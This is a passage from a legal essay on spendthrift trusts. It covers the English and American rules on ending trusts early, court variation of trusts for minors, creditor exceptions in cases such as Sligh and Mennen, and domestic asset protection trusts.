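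At common law, courts presumed that beneficiaries could not end a spendthrift trust while the protected interest lasted. This made some sense, because there would be little point in forbidding Ana to sell her income if she and her children could agree to break up the trust and share the capital. But many lawyers add the clause automatically, so it may not be evidence of what the settlor wanted. The code therefore offers states an optional subsection, 411(c), under which a spendthrift clause "is not presumed to constitute a material purpose".

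States treat spendthrift clauses differently. Under *760 ILCS 3/411*, Illinois judges must consider the clause as a factor but can end the trust despite it. Greenleaf Trust counts Michigan among twelve states that adopted nearly all of the code but left out subsection (c), and warns that Michigan treats the clause as a material purpose unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. Florida's statute, reproduced by PTM Legal, lets the trustee and all the qualified beneficiaries modify some trusts after the settlor's death without going to court, even if the trust has a spendthrift clause.

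The Illinois approach is better suited to standard wording because a judge there can give weight to a clause that a worried mother asked for and discount one that a lawyer copied from a form. In Michigan, a settlor who never thought about the clause may have made the trust much harder to end.

In Arkansas, a living settlor and all the beneficiaries can together end a trust even if a material purpose remains, according to PocketLaw's *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent*.

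### Emil's claim under both rules

Emil's father could have worded the gift in several ways, and each changes what Emil can do at 22:

| Terms of the gift | English rule | American rule |
|---|---|---|
| "To Emil, payable at 30" | Emil can take the $500,000 now | Emil normally waits, but can sell his right for perhaps $463,000 |
| The same, with a spendthrift clause | Emil can take the $500,000 now | Emil normally waits and cannot sell |
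| To Emil if he reaches 30, otherwise to an adult cousin | Emil and his cousin can take the fund if they agree | They can take it only if no material purpose remains |
| To Emil if he reaches 30, otherwise to his children | Emil needs a court to agree for children not yet born | He needs the children's interests represented and must also pass the purpose test |

Under the first wording, a prudent Emil is better off in England, where he can invest the fund himself or use it to train for a profession. A careless Emil is probably better off in America if he is likely to become more careful by 30. Neither rule requires a judge to find out whether he is prudent. The English rule depends on his age, mental capacity and share of the fund, while the American test depends mainly on what his father wanted.

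The English rule can remove protection that someone badly needs. Disinherited's *Collapse of Gift* describes a British Columbia case about a trust created by court order as part of a structured settlement, which normally pays out money over time. The court applied the rule even though the Public Trustee argued that letting the beneficiary end the trust at 19 would defeat the purpose of the settlement.

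The rule also protects heirs' freedom unevenly. A father with a good lawyer can prevent his son from ending the trust alone by giving a small interest to unborn grandchildren, while an equally worried father who writes his own will may fail to restrain his son. Anthony Grant's *Saunders v Vautier is bad law and should be repealed* criticises New Zealand for enacting a version of the rule in its Trusts Act 2019, because the rest of the Act is meant to carry out settlors' intentions.

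### *Re T's Settlement Trusts*

English courts can sometimes add protection before a beneficiary is old enough to end a trust. They once had very little power to do so. In *Chapman v Chapman* (1954), Lord Simonds said it was not a court's job to alter a trust because the change might help a child. The Variation of Trusts Act 1958 then allowed courts to consent to changes on behalf of minors and unborn people if the changes were for their benefit.

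In *In re T's Settlement Trusts* (1964), Justice Wilberforce had to decide whether to restrict a young woman's share of a trust. She was due to receive it outright in eighteen days, when she turned 21, and the court could not restrict it after that. The application described her as "alarmingly immature and irresponsible as regards money".

The first proposal was to transfer the young woman's share to new trustees, who would hold it on protective trusts for the rest of her life and then for her descendants. According to the High Court's judgment in *Swan & Ors v Gibbs & Ors* (2020), Wilberforce refused because this was a completely new settlement, although the applicants called it a variation. He objected that it went well beyond her particular needs, according to the same court's judgment in *Allfrey v Allfrey & Ors* (2015).

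He approved a narrower plan. The existing trustees would keep her share on protective trusts until she reached a specified age, which a model answer from Oxford University Press gives as 30. The first plan would have given her capital permanently to her descendants, but this one let her receive it later, once she had had time to mature.

Counsel had argued that "benefit" in the Act was not limited to money. Wilberforce thought the argument had "much force", but he was wary of taking it too far because he did not know how much weight to give the young woman's own wishes. If they counted, he thought it might be better to wait until she could decide for herself; otherwise, the court would have to estimate what was good for her from the views of parents and of medical and psychological experts. He was prepared to treat temporary protection from her own immaturity as a benefit, but not lifelong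 control of her property.

The timing matters more to the moral question than to the legal one. The court could use the Act to consent for her only because she was a minor, but its reason for doing so was how she handled money. Eighteen days later she would have been an adult, and no judge could have consented for her under the Act, though she was unlikely to have become any better with money by then.

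### Consent for people who cannot give it

Later judges also accepted that a delay or a non-financial gain could be a benefit. In *In Re Holt's Settlement* (1969), Justice Megarry approved a plan that postponed children's interests. In *Re Weston's Settlement Trusts* (1968), the Court of Appeal refused to let a family move its trusts to Jersey to avoid tax, partly because it thought the children would be better off growing up in England. Defining benefit broadly enough to include a good upbringing gives judges a lot of room to apply their own tastes, though the court may have been right about Jersey.

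Justice Norris tried to limit that room in a case about a three-year-old, Rory Greenstreet. As WTLR's *Wright & anr v Gater & anr* (2012) reports, Rory stood to inherit at 18 from his father and grandfather, whose estates had passed to him within a year. His mother wanted him to wait until he was 30. The plan would also have saved £89,000 in inheritance tax, but he would have had no right to income for twelve years.

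According to the Law Gazette, Norris asked whether a prudent adult, acting out of intelligent self-interest and after careful thought, would be likely to accept the plan. He found nothing about Rory, a toddler, to suggest he would be unable to handle money at 29. He also thought that Rory, as a young adult, had a right to independence from relatives who "controlled the purse strings". But Rory could expect about £750,000 at 18, which Norris thought any reasonable person would see as risky. He approved a plan that would give Rory the income from 18, a tenth of the fund at 21 and the rest at 25.

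The worry about consent remains, because a judge who "consents" for Rory is making the decision himself. The plan also makes that decision harder for Rory to undo at 18. He cannot use *Saunders v. Vautier* on his own, because his right to most of the fund depends on his reaching 25 and other people will take it if he doesn't. Independent representation is therefore especially important. Norris criticised the application because Rory's mother had both proposed the plan and acted for him in court. He wanted a family friend or a professional, with a separate barrister, to examine the plan solely in Rory's interest.

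Unborn beneficiaries can never object unless they are born. In *Swan v Gibbs*, a 55-year-old man and his two adult daughters wanted to prolong family trusts for up to 125 years, largely to save tax and keep shares in family companies. They agreed to give up their chances of receiving the capital outright. Most of the unborn beneficiaries stood to gain, but if the man had a third child, that child would lose the same chance as the daughters. The judge, Master Teverson, had to assume that such a child would be born, however unlikely that was. He approved the change partly because the family would treat the child like the daughters, who had consented.

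That is a reasonable guess about what the child would want, but two sisters' consent is weak evidence that a third would consent. A stronger reason to approve the arrangement is that the child might share in its other gains. American statutes also provide substitutes for consent. Kansas's version of section 411 lets a judge end a trust without every qualified beneficiary's agreement, if satisfied that those who have not agreed are adequately protected.

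### A court power to lift restraints

Hirsch proposed a "safety valve" for American law because settlors misjudge their heirs and cannot foresee the future. It would let a beneficiary ask a court to end a restraint on selling that was manifestly unsuitable or that later events had made obsolete. He compared it to *cy pres*, which lets courts redirect a charitable gift when its original purpose becomes impossible. He also called it "meta-paternalism", since the court would be protecting heirs from misguided attempts to protect them.

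Such a power would help Ana if she needed $150,000 for an operation that her mother had never considered. It would also help David if he could show that his restraint had been a mistake from the start. It would not help Emil if he simply wanted the money at 22, because his father had expected that. Some writers would go further and lift the restraint from any fully competent beneficiary, which would free most adult heirs and bring American law close to the English rule.

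The *Uniform Trust Code*, completed five years after Hirsch wrote, contains part of what he wanted. Section 412 lets a court change or end a trust if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, doing so will further the trust's purposes. Ana could use this provision if she could connect the operation to her mother's wish to support her. David would find it harder to use, because his complaint is that the restraint never suited him.

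Judges may be no better than parents at deciding what an heir needs, and Hirsch concedes that the problem of who will guard the guardians is "inescapable." He answers that a judge who considers changed circumstances at least has the facts, while the settlor had to predict them. This is convincing for Ana's operation, which a judge can verify from medical records, but less so for David, because a judge may see him for only a morning and would know him less well than his mother did after decades.

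The record of judging suitability is not very encouraging either. Arizona and Georgia once made spendthrift protection depend on whether a court found it suitable, but Hirsch reports that no state still had such a rule by 1995. Austin Scott, who wrote a leading treatise on trusts, doubted that the law could draw a line between heirs who needed protection and those who did not. But a judge considering one petition does not need a general line, only evidence about one person, which Norris asked for and did not get in Rory's case.

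It also matters who is asking. In *Re T*, the applicants wanted a judge to restrict a young woman who had not clearly agreed. Under Hirsch's proposal, an adult would ask a judge to remove a restriction that someone else had imposed. If the judge wrongly refuses, David loses only his legal costs and might apply again when he has better evidence. But Clara may gamble away the whole fund if the judge wrongly removes her restriction, and no later order can recover the money.

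A court could reduce that danger by releasing money in stages, as Norris did for Rory, or for a particular purpose. It could let the trustee pay for Ana's operation or David's share of the practice and leave the rest of the fund in trust. The judge would then have to assess one expense instead of predicting how the heir will behave for the next twenty years.

The Alberta Law Reform Institute's paper considers requiring court approval before beneficiaries end any trust early. Wilde argues, against the general view, that English courts already have some discretion to refuse a *Saunders v. Vautier* request, though he accepts that its scope is unclear. If he is right, a judge might be able to refuse a vulnerable 19-year-old who wants to break up a structured settlement.

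## What the protection costs creditors and the public

Ana can refuse her mother's gift if she dislikes its terms, and can sometimes ask a court to change them. Her creditors can do neither, although the spendthrift clause may cost them money, so the benefit to Ana is not enough to justify it. In 1935 a New Hampshire court, which Hirsch quotes, called the right to seize a debtor's property a public regulation beyond private control. It asked why a settlor who could bar seizure could not also bar taxes. Hirsch thinks this begs the question, because a legislature can let settlors limit creditors' rights, and the issue is whether it should.

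The protection's cost to creditors may depend on how they came to be owed money. A bank can choose whether to lend to a trust beneficiary and at what interest rate, but a pedestrian she runs over or a child she fails to support has no such choice.

### What lenders lose

Gray and later critics complained that these trusts make beneficiaries look rich and so mislead lenders. Hirsch accepts that lenders once relied on appearances. James Boswell, the eighteenth-century diarist, asked for expensive goods on credit from a London shopkeeper he had never dealt with, to see whether he would be trusted, and the shopkeeper agreed. Modern lenders check credit records instead. They also have little reason to mistake the fund for Ana's property, because the trustee holds it.

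A lender who knows about the trust can charge Ana more, ask for a guarantee or turn her down. One who lent to her before she inherited was not counting on the trust money. The protection gives her a reason to borrow recklessly, since she has less to lose, but Hirsch expects lenders to become more cautious to the same degree. That is a good answer for banks but a worse one for the friend who lent Ryan, the gambler, $50,000. Hirsch concedes that loans made out of friendship or family duty may raise moral claims that commercial loans do not.

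Even banks don't price every loan separately, because investigating each borrower costs money. Suppose a bank lends $10,000 for a year to each of 100 people and needs $1,050,000 back. If two borrowers pay nothing, each of the other 98 must repay about $10,714. If a third borrower also pays nothing because a trust protects his money, each of the remaining 97 must repay about $10,825, which is about $110 more. Trust beneficiaries are mostly richer than other borrowers, so poorer people help to pay for the beneficiaries' protection.

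Hirsch defends even this subsidy. When everyone pays the same rate, safe borrowers, who tend to be richer, pay too much and so borrow too little. Trusts make some rich borrowers riskier, which brings the common rate closer to the cost of lending to them. He calls this a "second-best solution". The point about efficiency is reasonable, but it doesn't show that charging the poorer borrower an extra $110 is fair.

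He also points out that a forced sale can cost a debtor more than it brings her creditors, because few people want to buy a stranger's trust income. That argument is weaker under the *Uniform Trust Code*, which lets a court order the trustee to pay a creditor year by year instead of forcing a sale.

### Creditors whom the clause does not stop

Section 503 of the code lets some creditors collect from a trust despite a spendthrift clause. A beneficiary's child, spouse or former spouse who has a court order for support can ask a court to attach present or future payments from the trust. In one of CALI's exercises, a beneficiary named Ivan refuses to support a son born of an affair, and the boy needs emergency surgery costing $150,000. The boy's mother can't just send the bill to the trustee, but she can have Ivan's payments attached if she obtains a support order against him that covers it.

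The same remedy is open to anyone with a judgment for services that protected the beneficiary's interest in the trust, such as a lawyer who defeated a credit card company's attempt to seize the fund. This exception also helps beneficiaries, because a lawyer who could not collect would have little reason to take the case. State and federal governments can collect debts such as unpaid taxes to the extent a statute allows. The second edition of the *Restatement* also made an exception for suppliers of necessities, such as doctors and grocers, but the code does not.

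States have both narrowed and expanded the list of exceptions. The Vermont General Assembly's *Exceptions to spendthrift provision* leaves out spouses. The New Hampshire General Court's *Creditor's Claim Against a Beneficiary of a Trust Containing a Spendthrift Provision* lets a spouse or former spouse collect only "basic alimony", the part of an award that covers the most basic food, shelter and medical needs. The Utah Legislature's *Spendthrift Provisions* (2018) added crime victims with a judgment ordering the beneficiary to pay them restitution. A later version of the Utah statute, in FindLaw's *Exceptions to spendthrift provision*, also covers the state's debt collection office when it is collecting restitution.

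| Creditor | Uniform Trust Code | Vermont | New Hampshire | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child owed support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spouse or former spouse | Yes | No | Basic alimony only | No |
| Provider of services that protected the interest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government, where a statute allows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crime victim owed restitution | No | No | No | Yes |
| Other injured person | No | No | No | No |

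Utah's exception depends on a restitution judgment. It would help someone hurt by a drunk driver if a court had ordered the driver to pay restitution. A pedestrian injured by ordinary careless driving would normally have only a civil judgment for damages, which does not qualify.

### What creditors can reach in a discretionary trust

In a discretionary trust there may be no payment to attach, and section 504 of the code does not let ordinary creditors force one. If the trust has no spendthrift clause, a court can still order the trustee to pay Ana's creditor any money the trustee decides to pay her, but the trustee can respond by paying nothing. If there is a spendthrift clause, the creditor has to wait until Ana receives the money, so it cannot collect rent that the trustee pays directly to her landlord.

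The code treats family support differently. Suppose the trust requires the bank to meet Ana's reasonable living costs, which are $30,000 this year, but the bank pays her only $10,000, which she spends. If she owes $25,000 in child support, a court can order the bank to pay a fair amount towards that debt, up to the $20,000 it failed to pay her. A credit card company owed the same $25,000 could not get such an order.

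A Pennsylvania court went further in *Drevenik v. Nardone*, which CALI reprints. John Nardone had fallen $2,456 behind on support for his two sons. His mother had left half her estate in trust for his "support, education, and welfare", and his brother, as trustee, had sole control of payments. John was willing to pay the support, but his brother resisted. The court did not find that the brother had abused his discretion, but it still ordered him to pay the arrears and $140 a month from then on, out of principal if necessary.

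The judges reasoned that supporting John included supporting his children, since the trust would have fed them if they had lived with him. They added that public policy would have required the same result even if his mother had meant to exclude her grandchildren. This limits the argument that a settlor may restrict a gift because the property is hers, since even a settlor who is free to leave her grandchildren nothing may not help their father live comfortably while he leaves them unsupported.

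### *Sligh v. First National Bank*

In January 1993 Gene Lorance, drunk and uninsured, had a collision in Mississippi that broke Will Sligh's spine and paralysed him. Lorance was sentenced to prison. Sligh and his wife, Lucy, sued him and won a default judgment of $5 million, including $1.5 million in punitive damages. Lorance's only assets were his interests in two trusts set up by his late mother, which held about $314,000, roughly 6% of the judgment. The trustee, a bank, could spend any or all of the money on him, but the terms barred his creditors from collecting from the trusts.

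The Slighs alleged that Lorance's mother knew he was an alcoholic who regularly drove drunk and had repeated convictions for it. They also alleged that she designed the trusts so that he could keep doing so without paying for the harm he caused.

The court that heard their appeal had upheld spendthrift trusts since 1892, for three reasons. In the Mississippi Supreme Court's *William B. Sligh v. First National Bank of Holmes County* (1997), Justice Mills found that none of them justified turning the Slighs away:

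- Creditors should find out what a borrower can pay with, but a man about to be hit by a car cannot investigate the driver.
- The public has an interest in keeping a spendthrift out of poverty, but protecting Lorance might impoverish the man he had paralysed. If one of them had to be poor, the court preferred that it be the one at fault.
- Owners may give property on their own terms, but only within the limits of public policy, as the existing exceptions already showed.

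Mills added that punitive damages are meant to deter but cannot deter someone whose income nobody can seize. The court voted seven to two to let victims of gross negligence or intentional wrongs collect from a spendthrift trust once they had exhausted the wrongdoer's other assets.

The court's sympathy for the Slighs was easier to defend than some of its reasoning. It held that judges in such cases should presume the settlor intended to let the beneficiary do harm without paying for it. That presumption is plausible for a mother who knows her son drives drunk, but it would be false of most parents. The court also let the Slighs take the whole fund, although Virginia Tate and William Bardin stood to inherit whatever was left when Lorance died. It reasoned that the bank could have spent everything on Lorance. But the bank might not have spent it all, and Tate and Bardin had injured nobody.

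Justice Prather dissented, pointing out that only Louisiana had such an exception and that its legislature, not its courts, had created it. She thought one tragic case was a poor reason to change a rule on which many families had relied. Less than six months after the decision, Mississippi's legislature restored the old rule through the Family Trust Preservation Act of 1998, which protects a beneficiary's interest from money judgments until the trustee has paid the beneficiary.

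### Later claims by injured people

New Hampshire had been one of the last states to refuse to enforce spendthrift trusts, but it had a statute protecting them by the time Lorie Scheffel tried to collect from one. She had won a default judgment of $551,286 against Kyle Krueger for sexually assaulting her young child, filming the assault and broadcasting the video online. Krueger's grandmother had left him a trust that paid him its income at least every quarter and would let him draw on the principal when he turned fifty.

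In *Scheffel v. Krueger* (2001), the New Hampshire Supreme Court rejected Scheffel's claim against the trust. The statute made exceptions for trusts that beneficiaries set up for themselves and for fraudulent transfers, so the judges presumed that the legislature wanted no others. Scheffel also argued that the trust should end because the beneficiary was in prison and did not need it for his support or education. The court disagreed because the trust could still serve its purpose while he was in prison and after his release. Scheffel could pursue the income only after the trust had paid it to him.

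Maryland's highest court had more freedom in *Duvall v. McGee* (2003), since judges, not legislators, had made the state's rules on spendthrift trusts. James McGee was convicted of felony murder for his part in a robbery at Katherine Ryon's home in which she died. His mother had left him a trust worth about $877,000. Ryon's estate settled its claims against him for a judgment of $600,000. It agreed not to take his regular payments from the trust and then tried to collect from the principal.

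The majority, whose opinion CALI also reprints, held that family support and taxes are duties, whereas a judgment for injuring someone is an ordinary debt. It accepted that Ryon could not have checked McGee's finances, but saw no reason to create an exception on that ground, because Maryland's courts had not based the exceptions for support and taxes on it. The estate also argued that criminals should not profit from their crimes. The court answered that McGee's money came from his mother and had nothing to do with the killing.

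Judge Battaglia dissented, and her argument about duties and debts was stronger than the majority's. The law imposes the obligation to pay for an injury, just as it imposes the obligation to support a child, whether or not the person agrees. She also recalled that Maryland had first accepted spendthrift trusts in 1888 partly because creditors could read the terms before lending. If that reason does not apply to a murder victim, making the victim's estate bear the loss needs another justification. The majority could still have argued that a child depends on regular support in a way that an estate does not, but that would not distinguish a child from someone in Will Sligh's position.

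The Mennen family's dispute involved much more money. In 1970 George Mennen set up a trust for each of his four children and their descendants, funded with stock in the family company. His son Jeff became a trustee of his brother John's trust. After the company was sold in 1992, Jeff put much of that trust's money into young companies run by his friends, and the trust lost nearly everything. John's side of the family won an $88 million judgment against Jeff, according to Justia's *Mennen v. Fiduciary Trust International of Delaware*. Most of Jeff's wealth was in his own trust, where an independent trustee had resisted his investment suggestions.

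In *Kathryn Mennen et al v. Wilmington Trust Company et al* (2015), Abigail LeGrow, the judicial officer who heard the case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, refused to let the plaintiffs collect from Jeff's trust. She wrote that the arguments for an exception were appealing but that the state's statute did not allow her to add one. A comment in the third edition of the *Restatement* suggests that courts might deny protection to a beneficiary whose "persistently reckless behavior causes serious harm to others", but she noted that it cites no case in which a court had considered this. The statute also prevents creditors from using less direct methods, since a court may not order a trustee to tell a creditor about payments or forbid the trustee to make them.

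John's family also invoked the rule that when a trustee misuses the money of a trust of which he is also a beneficiary, courts can sometimes make good the loss from his share. LeGrow would not extend that rule to Jeff's separate trust, because his children and grandchildren were also beneficiaries of it. She called it "a hollow form of equity" to punish one innocent group to compensate another. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the result for the reasons she had given in *Mennen v. Fiduciary Trust International of Delaware* (2017).

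LeGrow's concern for Jeff's children is a good reason not to empty the fund, as the Mississippi court was prepared to do to Tate and Bardin, but a weaker reason to protect payments the trustee has decided to make to Jeff himself. She also found that Jeff had treated John's trust as a "piggy bank" and could do so knowing that his own trust would keep him secure. That supports the worry that protection encourages people to take risks with other people's money, though it is only one judge's view in a single case.

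### When the beneficiary runs the trust

A spendthrift clause may also fail because the beneficiary has too much control. In March 2026, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled in *Frank J. Kokoszka v. James Samatas Discretionary Trust et al* on a trust of which the debtor, James Samatas, was a co-trustee. The court considered both the trust's terms and how the people involved had behaved. The other trustee had been "uninvolved and hands-off". After a four-day trial, the court found that Samatas had exercised enough control over the fund to cancel the spendthrift protection, so the fund belonged to his bankruptcy estate. It also found that he had transferred personal property to the trust to keep it from his creditors, and it let the bankruptcy trustee recover the value. McCall, Fraidenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Private Wealth 2026*, add that the court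 ruled on the alternative ground that the trust was Samatas's alter ego.

In *Morrison v. Doyle*, by contrast, Minnesota's highest court upheld the spendthrift protection although Doyle was both trustee and beneficiary. His lenders accused him of paying himself money in breach of the trust's terms. The court held that such a breach was irrelevant to whether the trust was a spendthrift trust, and noted that the remedies for a trustee's misconduct generally belong to the other beneficiaries. Those were Doyle's four children, who had agreed to his becoming trustee and had little reason to sue him for withholding money from his lenders.

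The Illinois approach makes more sense if the purpose is protection, because creditors should not lose out because of a clause that barely restrains the beneficiary. But the results of a test based on conduct are harder to predict, and a beneficiary who serves honestly as trustee may not know how much involvement is too much.

### Keeping heirs off public support

Defenders of these trusts have long argued that the public gains from them too, because taxpayers may have to support an heir whose creditors take everything he has. Mississippi's court wrote in 1892 that the public had an interest in a spendthrift child not becoming "a public burden".

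The concern that an heir will become a public burden justifies only limited protection. Hirsch notes that a large trust may shield more than an heir needs to stay off welfare. Suppose $18,000 a year would keep Ana from needing public support. Her creditors could then take the other $22,000 of her $40,000 income without making her a public burden, and they would recover $200,000, without interest, in a little over nine years.

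The public also loses money when creditors cannot collect. Hirsch points out that businesses can deduct bad debts from their taxable income. If a company cannot collect $100,000 and pays tax at 21%, the deduction costs the government up to $21,000. He concludes that it is unclear which outcome is worse for the public and that the answer may vary by case. Losses like Will Sligh's weaken the argument further, because an injured person who cannot collect may end up on public support himself.

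According to Hirsch, a few states protect only as much trust income as a court thinks the beneficiary needs for support. California has a version of this rule. At the Lectern's *Bankrupt beneficiary of spendthrift trust has only limited protection for his interest* (2017) reports a state supreme court decision that lets ordinary creditors reach trust distributions, with limited exceptions for money explicitly intended or actually required for the beneficiary's support.

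Families set up special needs trusts so that a disabled person can have extra money without losing public benefits. Colorado's statute, published in Public.Law's *Exceptions to spendthrift provision*, removes the usual exceptions to spendthrift protection for such a trust if applying them might make the beneficiary lose Medicaid or other public support. Saving public money can't justify this protection, though there may be other good reasons to let a disabled person have both the trust and the benefits.

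### The case against these trusts and the best defence

The legal scholar Carla Spivack argues that these trusts are bad public policy because they let debtors avoid debts they agreed to pay, deny compensation to injured people, and remove a deterrent to dangerous behaviour. She also criticises newer trusts that keep family wealth out of the tax system for generations, and those that people set up to protect their own property.

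Her objection about injured people is the strongest, because the pricing argument that applies to lenders does not apply to them. Her point about deterrence is harder to judge. The threat of prison did not stop Lorance from driving drunk, so the threat of losing trust income might not have either. It might have mattered more to Jeff Mennen, who made investment decisions over many years. Her complaint about lost tax revenue is mainly about how long a trust can last and how the state taxes it, which a spendthrift clause does not determine.

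Spivack thinks attempts to change the law by statute have failed, and proposes that courts instead use *numerus clausus*, an old doctrine under which property law recognises only a fixed set of forms of ownership and private owners cannot invent new ones. She argues that this rules out spendthrift trusts. The proposal faces a difficulty in states such as Delaware and New Hampshire, where the legislature has expressly approved these trusts, because a doctrine that limits private owners does not easily extend to legislatures.

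Hirsch makes the best case for the protection, at least against commercial lenders. They can refuse to lend or charge for the risk, and they can spread their losses over many loans, which a single debtor cannot do. He also doubts that they would gain much from abolishing it. A father with an insolvent daughter would seldom leave her money that her creditors could take. He might instead leave it to her brother and ask him informally to look after her. Gray thought such evasion was "not so easy", and the brother may indeed keep the money or go bankrupt himself. But many families would probably accept those risks rather than pay a bank that had lent carelessly.

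Part of this defence also applies to injured people. Scott, the treatise writer, conceded that a victim is no worse off than if the wrongdoer had owned nothing, but he still found it "rather shocking" that someone could go on enjoying an income without paying the people he had hurt. An exception could address this without taking the whole fund. Victims could attach payments to the wrongdoer or for his benefit, above what he needs for basic support, but not the shares of other beneficiaries.

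Under such a rule, the Slighs could have claimed part of whatever the bank paid Lorance, and Tate and Bardin would have kept their chance of inheriting the rest. The bank could still have left the Slighs with nothing by cutting Lorance's payments to the basic amount, but then he could not have lived comfortably on the trust.

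## Protection that people set up for themselves

Suppose Ana had earned the $1,000,000 herself by selling a business, and wanted a bank to hold it and pay her only $40,000 a year because she knows she overspends. The restraint would be her own choice, so even a soft paternalist could accept it, provided she understood what she was signing. It seems easier to defend than a restraint her mother imposed, yet American courts long kept creditors away from income a parent had given Ana but not from income she had set aside for herself.

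### Why courts protected gifts but not savings

Under the traditional rule, a restraint on an interest that the settlor keeps for herself is void. *The State of Domestic Self-Settled Asset Protection Trusts* (McDonald, Newton and Graessle, 2019) quotes the version in the third edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, which voids both the ban on selling the interest and the ban on seizing it.

Before 1997, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Domestic Asset Protection Trusts* (2022), creditors in almost every state could take as much as the trustee was allowed to pay the settlor. Under that rule, if the bank may pay Ana any part of her fund, a creditor owed $200,000 can collect in full, even if the bank has never paid her anything. If the terms limit her to $40,000 a year and keep the principal for her children, the creditor can take only the yearly payments.

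The rule depends on where the money came from. Charles Adams's creditors never had a claim on his brother's money, but Ana's creditors could have seized her $1,000,000 the day before she signed. Dilendorf's *When a Nevada DAPT Fails* quotes a federal court's explanation that California's rule stops people from putting property out of their creditors' reach while "still reaping the bounties of such property".

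A Delaware judge gave another reason in *Kulp v. Timmons* (2002), which Kaplan (2025) discusses in *Recent Court Decision Involving a Delaware Asset Protection Trust*. A spendthrift trust is supposed to protect the beneficiary from her own improvidence, and that purpose "is lost" if she runs the fund for her own benefit and owes duties to nobody else. This reason would not rule out protecting Ana, because her bank could refuse her, but the argument about where the money came from would, however sincere she is.

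Fairness to creditors doesn't explain why the rule also voids the ban on selling. But a ban on selling alone would not hold Ana to her resolution, because she could evade it by borrowing and defaulting. A court would also have to stop at least some of her later lenders from collecting from the trust.

### Alaska and the states that followed

Alaska's legislature reversed the rule in 1997, and Delaware passed a statute the same year. Lawyers call the trusts these laws allow domestic asset protection trusts, to distinguish them from the offshore trusts that some foreign countries already offered. Blattmachr and Delman call Alaska's statute the first in the country to give robust protection. But according to Trusts & Estates' *Domestic Asset Protection Trusts*, Missouri had amended its law in 1986 in a way that may have allowed such trusts.

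*Domestic Asset Protection Trusts*, a guide by the law firm Alper Law, describes how the usual version works. Ana puts her money into an irrevocable trust with an independent trustee in the chosen state. The trustee may pay her but never has to. Existing creditors typically have between 18 months (in Ohio and Tennessee) and five years (in Virginia) to challenge the transfer as fraudulent. Most of the statutes require them to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil claims.

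The states differ on which creditors can collect from these trusts. Nevada makes no exceptions, and in *Klabacka v. Nelson* (2017) its supreme court refused to let a spouse and children collect support from a Nevada trust. Mississippi requires the settlor to carry $1,000,000 of liability insurance, so an injured person can at least claim on the insurance.

The settlor may also keep a good deal of influence. In Arkansas, she can veto payments, direct the investments, and remove and replace the trustee (Hurst, Smith and Moore, 2026, *USA*). The power to replace the trustee does little harm if Ana only wants protection from lawsuits, but it is a serious weakness if she wants protection from herself, because she can look for a trustee who will agree to her requests.

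Either 20 or 21 states now allow these trusts, depending on whether Oklahoma is counted. McGuireWoods' *Connecticut Adopts Self-Settled Asset Protection Trust Legislation* (2019) listed 19 states, including Oklahoma. Alabama followed in 2021, and Arkansas is the most recent addition, described in Kaplan's *Arkansas Becomes The 21st State to Adopt Domestic Asset Protection Trust Laws* (2023). Jason's *Protecting Your Assets With a DAPT* (2026) reports that the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel, a body of specialist lawyers, also counted 21 in August 2025. Alper Law's list, as of September 2026, has the same states except Oklahoma, for a total of 20. The firm gives no reason for the omission, but it defines these trusts as irrevocable, and Oklahoma lets the settlor revoke the trust.

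None of the five most populous states has joined them. In Texas, supporters have sought a statute in several legislative sessions, most recently with House Bill 4058 in 2025, which did not become law. Clark and McIver (2026) report in *USA* that opponents worried about future child support and about conflict with the state's marital property law. Clark and McIver expect further attempts, partly because supporters want Texas to attract trust business.

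### How the trusts fare in court

In *United States v. Huckaby*, two Californians, Robert Huckaby and Joyce Tritsch, relied on Nevada's law. In 2011 they moved their South Lake Tahoe property into what they labelled a Nevada spendthrift trust. Bessemer Trust's *Estate Planning Tax Update Highlights Overview* (2026) notes that they did so a month after the Internal Revenue Service served a levy. They were the settlors, the only trustees and, during their lifetimes, the only beneficiaries. In March 2026 a federal judge held that California law governed land in California and let the government enforce its tax liens against Huckaby's interest.

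This is weak evidence against Nevada's statute. Greenleaf Trust's *Domestic Asset Protection Trust Fails* (2026) points out that the trust had no Nevada trustee, so it would have failed under Nevada law as well. The trust was also useless for self-control, because no independent trustee controlled the couple's access to the property.

The Delaware case on the CES 2007 Trust involved a much more careful settlor. Craig Schubiner, a Michigan property developer, set up the trust in 2007 for himself, his daughter, his surviving parent and his two brothers. An institutional trustee alone decided what to pay out. But Schubiner directed the trust's investments and managed the three companies in which it held 90% stakes, and one of his brothers could replace the trustee. A lender that financed a project by another of his companies in 2014 won a judgment of nearly $14 million against him in 2019. Since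 2020 he has maintained that he has no personal assets to pay it.

The lender asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to strike down the trust or its spendthrift clause. In May 2025 a magistrate recommended dismissing the case, finding that the trust satisfied Delaware's statute and that managing the companies did not make Schubiner in effect a trustee. In October the Vice Chancellor instead dismissed it for lack of standing, because the lender had not lent to the trust and the property transfers it complained of had not changed what the trust owned. The Vice Chancellor said the magistrate's analysis "appears correct" but called the conclusions "technically advisory opinions".

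Schubiner's lender has a weaker moral complaint than the tax authority had in *Huckaby*, because the trust was already seven years old when the lender made the loan. But the trust restrained Schubiner only slightly. Although he could not pay himself from it, he kept running the properties.

Other settlors have lost in courts outside the state whose law they chose. Alper Law, which sells offshore trusts as an alternative and so has an interest in saying so, states that no court has upheld one of these trusts against a creditor who sued elsewhere. Bessemer Trust's *Looking Ahead Hot Topics 2026* (2026) describes a Washington developer who set up an Alaska trust in 2008, when he knew the housing market was collapsing. A bankruptcy court applied Washington law instead of Alaska law and also found the transfer fraudulent.

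Federal bankruptcy law can defeat a self-settled trust even when the settlor lives in a state that allows such trusts. A bankruptcy trustee can undo a transfer to the trust made in the ten years before the bankruptcy filing if the debtor intended to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. In *Battley v. Mortensen* (2011), the court undid an Alaskan's transfer to an Alaska trust, and treated the trust's stated purpose of protecting the assets from creditors as evidence of that intent. A settlor who had written down a real worry about overspending might have done better.

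### Self-control or avoiding debts

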